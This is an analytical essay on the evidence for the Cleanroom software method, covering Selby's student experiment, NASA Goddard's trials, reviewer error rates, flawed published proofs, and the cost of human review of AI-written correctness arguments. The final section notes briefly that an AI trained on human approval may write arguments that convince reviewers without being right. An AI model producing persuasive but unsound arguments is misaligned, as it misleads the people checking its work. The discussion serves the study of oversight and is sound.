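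Of the 28 Cleanroom students who finished the course, 24 said they at least somewhat missed running their own programs. Missing it had no relation to how good their programs were. Most said they would use the method again as programmers, but only four would use it for every project.

### Doubts about the comparison

Researchers usually call a difference significant if p is below 0.05. Of the 17 measures that Selby and colleagues tabulated, only the number of deliveries meets this standard. They also used one-sided tests, which didn't allow for the possibility that Cleanroom was worse. Allowing for it would roughly double each p.

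The result for test sessions depends on whether repeated failures are counted. If the same failure happens in five sessions, the second row of the table counts it once and the third row counts it five times. The gap between the averages is wider with repeats, but p rises from 0.055 to 0.134. Selby and colleagues explain that Cleanroom systems had relatively more repeats, and infer that their developers had reviewed some parts of the program less carefully than others. By Mills's own argument for usage testing, the count with repeats is the more relevant measure, because a failure that happens often does users more harm, but the evidence for a difference is weaker on that measure.

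Another problem is that one control team was a single student with long professional experience, who worked alone because the second class did not divide evenly into threes. That student's program was among the two worst in the control group. Without it, the differences in completeness and test success are not close to significant, partly because four control teams are too few to show much. Selby and colleagues also compared the best six Cleanroom teams with the best three control teams, which strengthened the result for both measures, to significance levels of 0.045 and 0.034, but they chose this comparison after seeing the results.

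Because the groups came from different years, anything else that changed between the two classes could explain the results. Selby and colleagues thought any such bias favoured the control teams, who learned about modular design earlier in the course and whose teacher had another year of practice. They ran the Cleanroom class first so that its students would not think they were trying a new method against an old one. However, Selby must have known which method each team had used, and scoring the functions required some judgement.

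Selby tested both groups' programs independently, but the control teams also had their own tests, so the Cleanroom teams did at least as well with less information. However, the Cleanroom teams received test results for four or five releases each, while the three control teams that fell behind averaged fewer than two. This extra feedback could account for some of the difference in quality. The Cleanroom teams also had a strong reason to deliver on time, because they could only find out whether their programs ran by delivering them. That may be an advantage of the method, but it comes from the ban on running code rather than from better reviews.

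The experiment also provides little evidence about correctness arguments. The course covered program correctness, but Selby and colleagues describe the teams as relying on reading, walkthroughs and inspections. How well a team did these reviews seems to have mattered, since the five Cleanroom teams with the least confidence in their reviews also had the five worst results in the final tests. However, the students reported their confidence after the project, when they already knew how many of their earlier tests had failed.

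The experiment suggests that small teams can stop testing their own programs without obvious harm if someone else tests them regularly. It is less certain that the teams gain anything. Selby and colleagues did not record how many hours the teams worked, so the reviews may have taken more time than the tests they replaced.

### Why NASA tried the method

NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center ran its Software Engineering Laboratory with the University of Maryland and a contractor, Computer Sciences Corporation. The laboratory treated ordinary projects as experiments, recording their costs and errors so it could compare the results of a new method with those its programmers usually achieved.

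*Evolving and Packaging Reading Technologies* (Basili, 1997) explains what led the laboratory to Cleanroom. In an earlier experiment, programmers had found more faults by reading code systematically than by testing it. The laboratory therefore added code reading to its normal process, but the researchers were surprised to find that this had very little effect on the number of defects. Programmers may have read carelessly because they expected testing to make up for their mistakes. According to Basili, a further experiment supported this explanation, because developers who could not test read more effectively than those who knew they could test later.

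Mills based the total ban on this same claim about behaviour. Basili's account is therefore some of the best support for the ban, but it gives no figures for the size of the effect.

### The first NASA project

The first trial was a project to develop a subsystem that would work out which way NASA's Upper Atmosphere Research Satellite was pointing. It lasted from January 1988 to January 1990, and the account by Green and colleagues covers it up to the end of system testing. The team began with four developers, one of whom left during design, and had two testers, briefly three. All of them also had other projects, so they sometimes switched between Cleanroom and the usual method in a single day. None had worked on this kind of application before. They took a one-week course, and an observer from Maryland spent 10 to 15 hours a week at Goddard answering questions and adapting the method.

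The team wrote about 31,000 lines of FORTRAN under Cleanroom rules. Another 2,900 lines, for screen displays, were outside the experiment. They delivered the work in six increments of about 5,000 lines, whereas similar systems at Goddard usually had one increment for every 60,000 to 80,000 lines. The developers wrote the code on personal computers and had no access to the mainframe that would run the program, so they could not even compile it. They gave the code to the testers on floppy disks.

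Each design went through at least two reviews. The developers each studied it alone for a few days, then met to discuss its faults. Once the author had written the code, two colleagues read it independently and marked faults for the author to correct. They repeated this until neither found any more, which usually took two or three rounds. Developers spent slightly more time reading code than writing it, while Goddard's programmers usually spent six times as long writing as reading.

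| Stage | Faults found | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Design reviews | 542, projected from a sample | 32% |
| Code reading | 883 | 53% |
| Compilation | 74 | 4.5% |
| Testing | 175 | 10.5% |
| Total | 1,674 | 100% |

The team thus removed nearly 90 percent of the known faults before running the first test. This is close to Mills and colleagues' figure of more than 90 percent. NASA also published the counts that are missing from IBM's results. Excluding the syntax errors that the compiler found, readers and testers together found 1,058 faults in the code, and the readers found 83 percent of them. Some faults probably escaped both groups, so the readers' share of all faults was probably lower.

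Green and colleagues also give percentages for different kinds of fault, from which one can calculate approximate numbers:

| Kind of fault | Found by readers | Found by testers | Readers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaring data wrongly | 168 | 9 | 95% |
| Using the wrong data | 283 | 40 | 88% |
| Wrong calculation | 79 | 19 | 80% |
| Wrong branch or loop | 71 | 21 | 77% |
| Passing wrong information between modules | 150 | 60 | 72% |
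| Wrong initial value | 44 | 21 | 68% |

The readers did best with mistakes that are often visible in a single line and worse with faults that depend on other code, such as a module that passes a distance in kilometres to one that expects metres. Functional verification should help most with such faults, because reviewers have to check that the pieces work together correctly. But the project could not test this, because the developers did not use functional verification.

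### Careful reading without functional verification

The developers read each program from the first line to the last, without working out what each control structure did, comparing that with an intended function, or answering correctness conditions. The Maryland researchers had given them a talk on *stepwise abstraction*, in which a reader works out what a small group of statements does, treats the group as a single action, and continues outwards until the effect of the whole program is clear. But Green and colleagues say the schedule left too little time to develop this skill, so the developers kept to the sequential reading already common at Goddard.

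Later accounts differ on how well stepwise abstraction worked in the first NASA project. Basili (1999), in *Evolving and Packaging Reading Techniques Through Experimentation*, lists "reading by step-wise abstraction effective and efficient" among the project's results. The 1990 report is more credible on this point because it describes what the developers did and why, and Basili was one of its authors. Basili's 1997 article says that the developers had learned stepwise abstraction but had not applied it as effectively as they should have. Part of the evidence was that the two readers mostly found different faults.

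Linger says the defect rates in IBM's collection, including the rate for this project, measure errors that remained after "correctness verification by development teams", but that does not accurately describe what happened at Goddard.

The readers compared the code with a detailed design, written in a mixture of English and programming notation, rather than only looking for suspicious lines. But unlike an intended function, this kind of design describes the steps the code should take, and those steps can be wrong.

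Other parts of Cleanroom were missing too. The developers tried to design the system as a set of state machines, which are similar to state boxes. This influenced how they divided up the program but left little explicit sign in the finished code. The project can therefore show what happens when developers cannot run their code, spend more time on design, and have two colleagues read every line, but not whether checking correctness conditions works better than careful reading.

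### Errors and productivity against Goddard's usual results

Testing found 3.3 errors per thousand lines, compared with the usual 6 for Goddard's projects. This comparison may understate the improvement, because the laboratory counted an ordinary project's errors only after unit testing. It did not formally track earlier errors, so nobody can make a fair comparison.

Green and colleagues also published before acceptance testing, the final check before the software went into use, and warned that the figures would need adjusting afterwards. If the usual figure of 6 included errors found in acceptance testing, the comparison was too favourable to Cleanroom in this respect.

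Later figures for the same project are less impressive. Linger gives 4.5 errors per thousand lines instead of 3.3. Basili says that the failure rate in testing fell by 25 percent, which matches a fall from 6 to 4.5, whereas a fall from 6 to 3.3 is 45 percent. The most likely explanation is that acceptance testing found more errors, but the two rates may also count different things. NASA's report counts each correction to the software as one error, even if it removes several faults. At 3.3 per thousand lines, the project had about 102 errors, which involved 175 faults. Linger gives the project's size as 40,000 lines, so 175 faults would be about 4.4 per thousand, close to Linger's 4.5. If Linger's rate counts faults, the higher figure would not mean that anyone had found more of them.

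Estimates of productivity changed in the same direction. Green and colleagues report 4.9 lines per staff hour, compared with the usual 2.9, an increase of 69 percent. Linger reports an increase of 80 percent, and Basili only about 30 percent. Some of the extra lines may have been unnecessary, since the subsystem grew from an estimated 22,000 lines to 34,000 including the displays. In *Software Process Improvement in the NASA Software Engineering Laboratory* (1994), McGarry, Pajerski and colleagues reviewed the first three Cleanroom projects and concluded that defect rates improved while productivity stayed about the same.

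Basili attributes the higher productivity on the first project mostly to less rework. Developers fixed 95 percent of faults in less than an hour each, compared with the usual 58 percent. This supports Mills's prediction that reviews would leave mostly simple blunders. Green and colleagues likewise report that developers corrected most faults on the day testers reported the failure, though a few took weeks, and that the first correction usually worked.

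The team also coped with changing requirements, which had been one of the managers' main worries. A typical ground system at Goddard needed 150 to 200 formal changes to its specification during development. Green and colleagues found that changes caused no more trouble than on other projects, and the developers thought the detailed designs made them easier. Their impression is some evidence that Cleanroom can work when the specification changes.

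The comparison is limited because it covers a single small project, an outside researcher was watching, and everyone knew that NASA was testing the method. Other programmers built the rest of the same satellite's ground system in the ordinary way, but Green and colleagues compare Cleanroom with Goddard's past average instead. Still, NASA recorded that average from its own projects, so it is a much better baseline than the unsourced range that Linger used for ordinary code.

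### Did the team make fewer mistakes?

Mills and colleagues claimed that Cleanroom reduces the errors programmers make from 50 or 60 per thousand lines to 25 or 30. The NASA team found 1,674 faults in 31,000 lines, or about 54 per thousand. The team seems to have made about as many mistakes as usual but found an unusually high proportion of them.

However, the two counts may not be comparable. NASA's total includes faults in designs that had not yet become code, and a quarter of the total is mistakes in declaring data. Mills and colleagues may have left out many of these. NASA's total is also a count of faults rather than errors, and in testing there were about 1.7 faults for every error. If the same ratio held in the earlier stages, the team made about 32 errors per thousand lines, only slightly above Mills's range for Cleanroom. But the real number of faults must be higher, because developers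 corrected some privately before and after the reviews.

NASA could not compare the 54 with its own ordinary projects either, because it did not normally record faults in designs. The project therefore neither confirms nor refutes Mills's claim that Cleanroom halves the number of mistakes. It better supports his other claim, that people can find most of their mistakes without running the program.

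### Random tests that were nearly identical

The testers intended to use statistical usage testing. They watched operators using similar systems, drew on their own experience, and wrote a profile of the inputs and options that users would choose. But the test cases generated from the profile hardly varied, because the subsystem offered few choices, ran through its steps in a fixed order, and took most of its data from other systems. An operator mostly starts it and lets it run.

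The testers eventually abandoned many of the test cases because they would have added little information. The schedule also made it hard to run the cases as planned. With six small increments, the testers needed simulated satellite data much earlier than usual, before the program that produced it was ready. Some of the data they received was incomplete or inconsistent. They often had to work out the correct results after running a test, and they postponed many checks until the last increment.

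Instead of using random cases, the testers checked every function on a list derived from the specification. They wrote extra cases for critical functions that tests drawn from the usage profile would rarely or never exercise. This was sensible, but it resembles ordinary testing by a separate team, and Green and colleagues report no mean time to failure.

The difficulty may be common in software that processes data with little human involvement. Most of the variation in such a program comes from the data, so a useful profile for the NASA software would have to describe how satellite measurements vary, including rare combinations and readings from faulty sensors. The testers would have needed a better source of simulated data to build that profile.

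The separation between developers and testers was not absolute either. Developers sometimes asked the testers for extra runs to help locate a fault, and once the testers had to build a special version of the program to find the cause of a failure. Because of the ban, a developer who was unsure how something on the mainframe worked might also spend longer searching manuals or asking colleagues than it would have taken to try it.

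### The later projects

NASA next ran two Cleanroom projects with better training and an easier way of transferring code to the testers. NASA staff built a 20,000-line system for another scientific satellite, and a contractor built a system of 150,000 to 160,000 lines.

The small project was a success. Basili says it reduced the error rate, as the first project had, but was less productive than the first. The large project did worse on both measures. McGarry and colleagues could not tell whether the method was hard to scale up or the team lacked training and motivation. Basili attributes the results to the project's size and to the contractor working elsewhere, with less access to support.

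One project is not enough to separate these explanations, because size, contractor and support all changed together. A fourth project was also large and built entirely by the contractor, and Basili calls its results "very positive", so neither size nor the use of a contractor seems to rule out success. By then, NASA had started letting developers compile their code before colleagues read it, so the version of Cleanroom that succeeded at this scale was less strict than the first.

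Linger gives a combined rate of 4.2 errors per thousand lines for the second and third projects, slightly better than the 4.5 for the first. This is hard to reconcile with the third project's poor reputation. The two projects had 170,000 lines in total, so they had about 714 errors. Even if all of these were in the third project, its rate would be about 4.8 per thousand lines, which is close to the first project's and below Goddard's usual 6. Linger published in 1993, perhaps before testing of the third project was complete. The combined rate also hides the difference between the two projects, because the third contributed nearly nine-tenths of the code.

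It is unclear how closely these teams' practice matched functional verification. In his 1999 slides, Basili described stepwise abstraction as effective in the later projects but added that developers still needed better training in it, which was also the conclusion after the first project.

Meanwhile, Goddard's other software was improving. In a talk summarised in NASA's *Proceedings of the Eighteenth Annual Software Engineering Workshop* (1993), McGarry reported that the average error rate fell from 4.5 per thousand lines in the mid-1980s to 1 in the early 1990s, while the share of code reused from earlier systems rose from 20 to 79 percent. The increase in reuse could explain most of the fall. If reused code contains no errors and the rates count all lines, 4.5 errors per thousand lines with 20 percent reuse is about 5.6 per thousand new lines. With 79 percent reuse, the same error rate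 in new code would give only 1.2 per thousand lines overall. So the fixed "usual" rate of 6 was no longer a reliable standard for judging Cleanroom's 4.2, though 4.2 was not necessarily worse than the new average.

At the same workshop, Rose Pajerski of NASA compared testing methods across 34 projects from the previous 15 years. One method was a compromise between Cleanroom and ordinary practice, in which developers ran their own unit tests and a separate team tested the whole system. According to NASA's summary, preliminary evidence showed fewer errors per thousand lines with this method than with either Cleanroom or Goddard's standard process.

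That is weak evidence for keeping unit tests. Projects with a lot of reused code had much lower error rates whatever the method, so the compromise may have looked good because more of its projects reused code. If the laboratory counted errors in its usual way, the comparison again left out the faults that developers found in their own unit tests.

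## How often people accept a wrong correctness argument

Linger defended the rule that everyone must agree by arguing that a mistake can survive a verification review only if every reviewer misjudges the same correctness condition. This is unlikely if the reviewers judge independently. For example, if each of four reviewers accepts 30 percent of wrong arguments, the probability that all four accept a given wrong argument is 0.3^4, or about 0.8 percent.

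Suppose that one wrong argument in ten depends on an assumption that nobody on the team would think to question, such as that integers never overflow. All four reviewers accept every one of these arguments, and together they accept 0.8 percent of the other wrong arguments. The total share accepted is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.0081, or about 11 percent, which is 13 times the 0.8 percent rate. A fifth reviewer would reduce it only to 10.2 percent, and adding more reviewers could not bring it below 10 percent.

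A team's reliability can therefore depend more on which mistakes its members share than on how careful each member is. Cleanroom reviewers usually take the same course, read the same intended functions and hear the same author explain the code. IBM didn't publish how many mistakes each reviewer caught, so its figures can't be used to work out how often reviewers missed the same ones. NASA recorded data closer to what that would require.

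### What two readers at NASA missed

In NASA's first Cleanroom project, two developers read each module separately. Green and colleagues report that the readers found 30 faults per thousand lines, not counting mistakes in comments, and that only 28.5 percent of these faults were found by both.

The overlap makes it possible to estimate how many faults both readers missed. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back, and see what share of the marked fish turns up in a second catch. If 44 percent of them do, the second catch probably includes about 44 percent of all the fish.

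Both readers found 28.5 percent of 30 faults, which is about 8.6 per thousand lines, and one reader alone found each of the other 21.4. If the readers were equally good, each found half of those 21.4 as well as the 8.6, or about 19.3 in total. The second reader therefore found 44 percent of what the first reader found. If that reader also found 44 percent of all the faults, there were about 43 per thousand lines:

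| | Faults per thousand lines |
|---|---|
| Both readers found | 8.6 |
| Only one reader found | 21.4 |
| Neither reader found (estimate) | 13.4 |
| Total (estimate) | 43.4 |

This estimate implies that the pair missed 31 percent of the faults and that a single reader would have missed 56 percent. Compilation and testing later revealed 249 more faults, about 8 per thousand lines, so the readers missed at least 21 percent. Either about five more faults per thousand lines remained after testing, or the 31 percent estimate is too high.

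The estimated total would be too high if one reader was better than the other. If one had found 24 faults per thousand lines and the other 14.6, with the same overlap, the estimate would be 41 instead of 43. Green and colleagues saw no consistent difference between readers, so this error is probably small.

The calculation also assumes that one reader's chance of finding a fault doesn't depend on whether the other found it. In practice, both readers tend to find the obvious faults and miss the obscure ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. If the readers look for different things, the overlap shrinks and the estimate is too high. Green and colleagues thought that their readers had read the code in different ways.

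Repeated reading affects the estimate more. Most modules went through two or three rounds, and the author corrected the faults after each, so a fault found by only one reader was gone before the other could find it in a later round. The overlap is therefore smaller than if both had kept reading the original code, and treating all the rounds as one makes the estimate too high.

Suppose instead that each reader finds 44 percent of the remaining faults in every round, independently of the other reader and of earlier rounds. The pair then misses 31 percent of the faults after one round, 10 percent after two and 3 percent after three. That would have left only one to three faults per thousand lines, but compilation and testing found eight. Perhaps the readers looked only at the corrections in later rounds, or the corrections introduced new faults. Or both readers may have kept missing the same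 faults however often they read the code. A module went to the testers only after the readers found nothing wrong with it, yet at eight faults per thousand lines, an average subroutine of 258 lines still contained about two faults.

These developers read line by line without checking correctness conditions, so a verification review might catch more. But they worked separately, whereas reviewers in a meeting all hear the same explanation and may hear each other's answers.

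### Published arguments that were wrong

Mistakes in published examples show what kinds of wrong argument people accept. *Observations of Fallibility in Applications of Modern Programming Methodologies* (Gerhart and Yelowitz, 1976) collects 13 flawed or doubtful examples from papers and books, many of which taught readers how to write correct programs. It is also the appendix to Gerhart's NASA report, *Development of a Methodology for Classifying Software Errors* (1976).

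One example came from a book that recommended careful reasoning over extensive testing. It was a program to search a table of N entries for a key:

```
I := 1
while I <= N and KEY is not TAB(I) do I := I + 1
```

According to the book, the loop stops either at the key or, if the key is missing, when I reaches N + 1. This is mathematically correct, because "I <= N" is then false, which makes the whole condition false regardless of the second half. But all except one of the PL/I compilers produced code that evaluated both halves, so the program tried to read entry N + 1, which did not exist, and could stop with an error. Gerhart and Yelowitz confirmed this by running the program on an IBM mainframe.

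Other programs matched specifications that were too weak. Several authors specified that a sorting program must put its numbers in order, but not that they must be the same numbers as before. A program that sets every number to zero satisfies that specification. Some specifications for searching allowed a program to "find" a missing item by writing it into the table. Gerhart and Yelowitz include an example by Mills among these sorting and searching programs.

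Gerhart had made a similar mistake in an earlier proof. A magic square is a grid of different numbers in which every row, column and main diagonal has the same sum. Gerhart's specification required equal sums but did not require the numbers to be different. A story about a professor who set the same problem as an exercise revealed the gap. One student submitted a program that filled the square with zeros, and the professor had to admit that it met the specification.

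Some of the other examples had faults in the programs themselves:

| Program | Flaw | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Line editor, with a published proof | It did not print the last word unless a space or new line followed it | Analysis in a paper on choosing test cases |
| Prime number finder, with a published proof | It confused a number with its position in a list, and ran forever | Gerhart and Yelowitz, who knew there was a mistake somewhere, worked through the first round by hand |
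| Generator of sequences without repeats | An extra "not" reversed a test | Someone studied the program in order to prove it |
| Telegram processor | It miscounted words | Its authors ran it |

The proof of the line editor showed that the words the program printed were printed correctly, but not that it printed every word. Gerhart and Yelowitz thought that authors concentrated on the difficult parts and neglected the start and end of the process because these seemed obvious. They considered most of the mistakes shallow and recommended testing programs as well as proving them.

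These examples cannot provide an error rate, because Gerhart and Yelowitz noticed the mistakes during ordinary reading and did not count the sound arguments they read. The examples do show that review can fail repeatedly, since many of the papers had been refereed before publication.

Some mistakes are much harder to find by testing. For example, a *binary search*, which searches a list by repeatedly halving the range, can overflow when the list is very long. In 2006 the programmer Joshua Bloch reported that the binary search in Java's standard library had contained this fault for about nine years. A well-known textbook version had the same fault, although its author had tested it and written a proof that it was correct.

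Even a careful proof of an important result can be wrong. In 1985 Leslie Lamport and Michael Melliar-Smith published an algorithm that keeps the clocks of several computers in step when some of the clocks are faulty, with a detailed proof. A few years later John Rushby and Friedrich von Henke worked through the proof with a computer program that required a justification for every step. They found flaws in the main theorem and in four of the five lemmas, the smaller results it depended on. They repaired the proof and, as far as they knew, none of the paper's readers had noticed the flaws.

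### The dispute over who checks a program proof

Mathematicians also sometimes accept wrong proofs and later correct them. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that mathematicians correct their mistakes through a social process that program proofs could never have.

On their account, writing a proof is only the first step. A mathematician explains it to colleagues, circulates a draft and submits it to referees. If other mathematicians find it interesting, they restate it in their own terms, generalise it and use it in other work, which gives them many chances to find a mistake. Finding one can take a long time. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and Percy Heawood found the flaw eleven years later. In another case, an American and a Japanese group produced proofs of contradictory results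 in topology and exchanged them, but neither group could find a mistake in the other's. Opinion moved towards the American result only when a third group obtained it too.

De Millo and colleagues thought that nobody would give a program proof this kind of attention, because it is long and dull and applies to only one program, which somebody will soon change. They accepted that people read proofs of short, elegant algorithms, but denied that large systems are just collections of such algorithms. They cited an estimate that more than half the code in a working system consists of user interfaces and error messages. They also pointed out that no proof can connect a formal specification to what people informally wanted.

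Communications of the ACM published readers' replies in November 1979 under the title *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs*. W. D. Maurer of George Washington University, who taught program verification, agreed that nobody can prove what users want, but thought it still worth proving that a program meets its specification. He rejected the claim that proofs of small parts do not add up to a proof of the whole. A main program with n subroutines needs only n + 1 proofs, because the proof of the main program can rely on what the subroutines do. This is the idea behind Linger's Axiom of Replacement.

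To show that program proofs can be exciting, Maurer told a story about a program that sorts 100 numbers in a single loop. At each position, the program compares two neighbouring numbers. If they are in the right order, it moves forward one place. Otherwise it swaps them and moves back one place, or forward if it is already at the start. A colleague could not prove that the loop always stops, because the position keeps moving back and forth. Maurer thought of the answer a mile down the highway and rushed back to the colleague's office to explain it.

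The answer was to count U, the number of pairs anywhere in the list that are in the wrong order. The quantity 2U − I + 99 is never negative while the loop runs, and it falls in every round. In a round without a swap, I rises by 1, so the quantity falls by 1. A swap reduces U by 1, which lowers the quantity by 2, and moving back adds only 1. A whole number cannot keep falling forever without becoming negative, so the loop must stop.

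De Millo and colleagues replied that the story supported their case. The sorting program was short and interesting, and they doubted that Maurer would think as hard about a report writer in an accounting package. Cleanroom has three correctness conditions for loops, and one is that the loop always stops. Here, an expert was unable to settle that question for a while. A team working through hundreds of conditions might simply agree that the loop obviously stops.

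Several years before his clock proof, Lamport also wrote to Communications of the ACM. He compared a program without an argument for its correctness to a conjecture in mathematics, and wanted the journal to require such arguments for the programs it published. These arguments would only have to meet the ordinary human standard of convincing other people. De Millo and colleagues replied that there was no objective evidence that verification worked even as well as unsystematic testing, only testimonials from people who practised it. That complaint was reasonable in 1979, and many later reports about Cleanroom also came from its advocates.

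Cleanroom avoids part of De Millo and colleagues' objection because its arguments are short and a group discusses them. But discussion is only the first stage of the process De Millo and colleagues describe. About five people hear a typical Cleanroom argument once. Nobody outside the team restates it or builds on it, and it often isn't written down for later examination. The clock proof was wrong even though it received far more scrutiny.

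Lamport later argued that people accept wrong proofs partly because ordinary prose makes it easy to skip a step without noticing. In a *structured proof*, the author numbers every step and lists the facts it depends on. Each step has its own short proof one level down, and so on until the steps are obvious. A reader can then check one step without holding the rest in mind, much as a Cleanroom reviewer checks one condition. It would also give a team the lasting record that spoken reviews lack. Structured proofs take longer to write, and they do not help if everyone accepts the same false statement at the lowest level.

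Practice mostly went the way De Millo and colleagues expected. Hoare (1996), who had done much to found program proving, surveyed how engineers made software reliable and found that proof played only a small direct role in large programs. He credited well-managed design reviews, many kinds of testing, the removal of errors from products already in use, and cautious over-engineering.

### Whether the mistakes that remain are easy to find

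Mills expected reviewers to miss some errors, and in 1993 he described failures during testing as "almost certain". His answer was that people make different mistakes when they reason about a program than when they debug it. In his view, debugging tends to leave deep mistakes, while a misjudged correctness condition usually leaves a simple oversight that testing will reveal. Verification and testing would then each catch errors that the other tends to miss.

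A reviewer who wrongly accepts one condition leaves a fault in one control structure, and the author can usually correct it there without changing the intended function. But a mistake in the intended function can affect much more of the program.

There is little direct evidence. Mills wrote that practice had shown the mistakes left by verification to be five times easier to find and fix than those left by debugging. The only source for this is the earlier 1987 article by Mills and colleagues, which reported that correction took about a fifth as long for the verified part of IBM's unnamed early project. The two articles therefore provide only one measurement.

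Mills and colleagues add that developers needed debugging to find and fix less than 0.1 percent of the defects reported in the verified software. With fewer than 1,000 defects, a rate below 0.1 percent has to be zero, and even Redwing had only 274. Mills and colleagues probably meant "never" rather than a measured rate.

More importantly, the factor of five measures how long corrections took, not how easily testers found the faults. A fault can be easy to correct but hard to find, like the delivery program's mistake with orders of exactly £50, or the overflow in a binary search, which takes one line to correct but went unnoticed for years. Project records also include only the faults that somebody found, so they will make the remaining mistakes look easy to find even if the difficult ones are still there.

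Some independent evidence supports Mills's claim that the faults left after verification are simple. Most of the mistakes that Gerhart and Yelowitz collected were shallow, and a few ordinary tests would have revealed many of them. Developers on NASA's first Cleanroom project also corrected faults quickly, but they did not use functional verification, so any thorough review may have the same benefit.

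Mills also cited three programs as evidence that fallible people can produce software with few or no failures. A 25,000-line program ran for ten months without an observed failure while controlling the network that collected data for the 1980 US census. A 65,000-line program controlled an IBM typewriter whose millions of users had reported no failures. The third was the space shuttle's software, with about 500,000 lines. Programmers used functional verification on all three, but the typewriter and shuttle teams also tested extensively, so their records cannot show how many mistakes remained after verification alone.

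The shuttle software failed once, before the first flight, when three of its five computers started in one time frame and two in another. This was a timing fault between computers, which Cleanroom's correctness conditions do not cover. It was also not the kind of simple oversight that Mills expected verification to leave behind.

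## Reviewing correctness arguments written by AI

An AI system could do most of the writing that made Cleanroom laborious, but people would still have to check the arguments. Whether the method suits AI-written code depends on how long the checking takes and how often people accept a wrong argument.

### How the review would work

People write or at least approve the top-level specification, because there is no higher level to check it against. The AI system then designs the program in small steps. For each piece, it supplies the code, an intended function, and a short reason why each correctness condition holds. Reviewers go through the conditions as a Cleanroom team would, and send back any code they cannot verify.

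Suppose the online shop asks for a function that removes cancelled orders from a list whose positions start at 0. The AI system returns this:

```
[remove every cancelled order from the list]
do
    i := 0

    [remove every cancelled order at position i or later]
    while i < length of list do
        [if order i is cancelled, remove it; then add 1 to i]
        if order i is cancelled then remove order i
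        i := i + 1
end
```

It also supplies this argument: the loop starts at the first order and moves forward one position per round until it reaches the end. It therefore looks at every order once, removing the cancelled ones and leaving the others alone, so no cancelled order remains when it stops. The argument sounds right, and a test with one cancelled order would pass.

The function has seven correctness conditions, and six of them hold. For example, the loop always stops, because each round leaves fewer positions to visit. The condition for a true guard fails. It requires that one round, followed by the loop's intended function, remove every cancelled order at position i or later. Suppose i is 3 and the orders at positions 3 and 4 are both cancelled. The round removes the first, so the second moves down to position 3, and then i becomes 4. The intended function then removes cancelled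 orders only from position 4 onwards, so it misses the one at position 3. The argument wrongly assumed that the loop looks at every order. Adding 1 to i only when order i is not cancelled fixes the error.

The reviewers find this only because the intended functions are precise. If the system had written "deal with the current order" beside the loop body, they would have had nothing to check.

### How an AI author differs from a colleague

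A Cleanroom author shared responsibility for any fault the team missed, so had a reason to want the others to find it. An AI system's training may instead have rewarded whatever people approved of, which could make its arguments more convincing without making them right more often.

Reviewers of AI-written code also know less about it. On Redwing, most reviewers worked on components that exchanged data with the one under review. People who review AI-written code may have had no part in its design, so they depend entirely on the written intended functions to understand it. One advantage is that the argument is written down, unlike most Cleanroom arguments.

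The argument doesn't have to describe how the model really arrived at the code. The model may have reproduced a familiar pattern and composed the argument afterwards, but if every condition holds, the code still matches its specification. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses *legibility* to mean that reasoning is clear and easy to check. It distinguishes this from explainability, which is about giving an account of the model's reasoning, right or wrong. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) likewise studies how someone can accept a claim by checking requested details, without seeing inside the model.

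This makes the reviewers' job more manageable, because nobody has a reliable way to find out how a model actually reasoned. But it applies only to valid arguments, and reviewers know for certain only that they found an argument convincing.

### What reading everything would cost

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript applications, used AI agents to translate its 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days. If each of four reviewers in a Cleanroom team checked that much code, with one condition for every three lines, they would each have about 178,500 conditions to check. At ten seconds per condition, each reviewer would need nearly 500 hours, or about 2,000 person-hours for the team.

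That is little time by the standards of older projects. NASA's first Cleanroom team produced 4.9 lines per staff hour over the whole project, and at that rate 535,000 lines would take about 109,000 hours. But a translation needs little new design, and Sumner thought that three engineers who knew the code could have done it by hand in about a year. At 1,800 hours each, that would be 5,400 hours, so the review alone would take more than a third as long as translating the code by hand.

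The reviewers would also fall far behind. At ten seconds per condition, they would read 18 lines a minute, while Sumner's agents wrote about 1,300 a minute at their peak. Four people working full time would need about 12 weeks to check what the agents produced in 11 days.

Ten seconds is probably also optimistic. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) report that programmers took an average of 133.5 seconds to judge a one-line statement about a short function. The table shows how much the total depends on this assumption. The last row uses three minutes, in line with Linger's later figure of "a few minutes".

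| Time per condition | Hours for each reviewer | Person-hours for four |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 496 | 1,980 |
| 133.5 seconds | 6,620 | 26,500 |
| 3 minutes | 8,920 | 35,700 |

The programmers in the experiment had to understand a new function almost every time and answer other questions about it, so a team working through one program should be faster. But even if the team spent only a quarter as long on each condition, the review would take longer than Sumner's estimate for doing the whole job by hand. The Rust version had also grown to about 780,000 lines by July, which would raise every figure in the table by nearly half.

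### Reading only the upper levels

A team could save most of this time by checking how the large pieces fit together and skipping the small ones. Suppose each piece of the program consists of five smaller pieces. About 80 percent of all the pieces are then at the lowest level, 16 percent are one level up, and 4 percent are higher. If reviewers skipped the lowest two levels, the estimate of 2,000 person-hours would fall to about 80. The real saving would be smaller, because intended functions near the top are longer and harder to compare.

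The Axiom of Replacement allows reviewers to work this way, but they would be trusting the lower levels without checking them. In the cancelled orders example, a reviewer who read only the top level would correctly conclude that setting i to 0 and then removing every cancelled order from position i onwards removes them all. They would miss the fault, which is one level down.

Spot checks of the lower levels would help measure quality, but not find a particular fault. If only one of the 178,500 conditions failed, reviewers who checked 1,000 at random would have about a 0.6 percent chance of finding it. If they checked 300 at random and all of them held, they could be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of all the conditions fail, which still allows for almost 1,800 failures.

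Checking everything also increases the risk of false alarms. Zhang and colleagues point out that each additional check protects against a false claim but gives a true claim another chance to be wrongly rejected. If reviewers rejected 1 percent of sound conditions, a program the size of Bun would produce about 1,800 false alarms. An AI system could rewrite the code for each one in moments, but people would have to check the new versions.

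### Whether people notice a wrong argument

Nobody seems to have published a trial in which people review AI-written code the Cleanroom way, checking correctness conditions one by one, and researchers count the wrong arguments they accept. In the closest experiment, Kaufman and Murali asked 86 Python programmers, two-thirds of them professionals, to judge *postconditions*, which are statements of what must be true when a function finishes. A postcondition is much like an intended function. Each participant judged ten postconditions written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two older OpenAI models, and about half of the ten were wrong.

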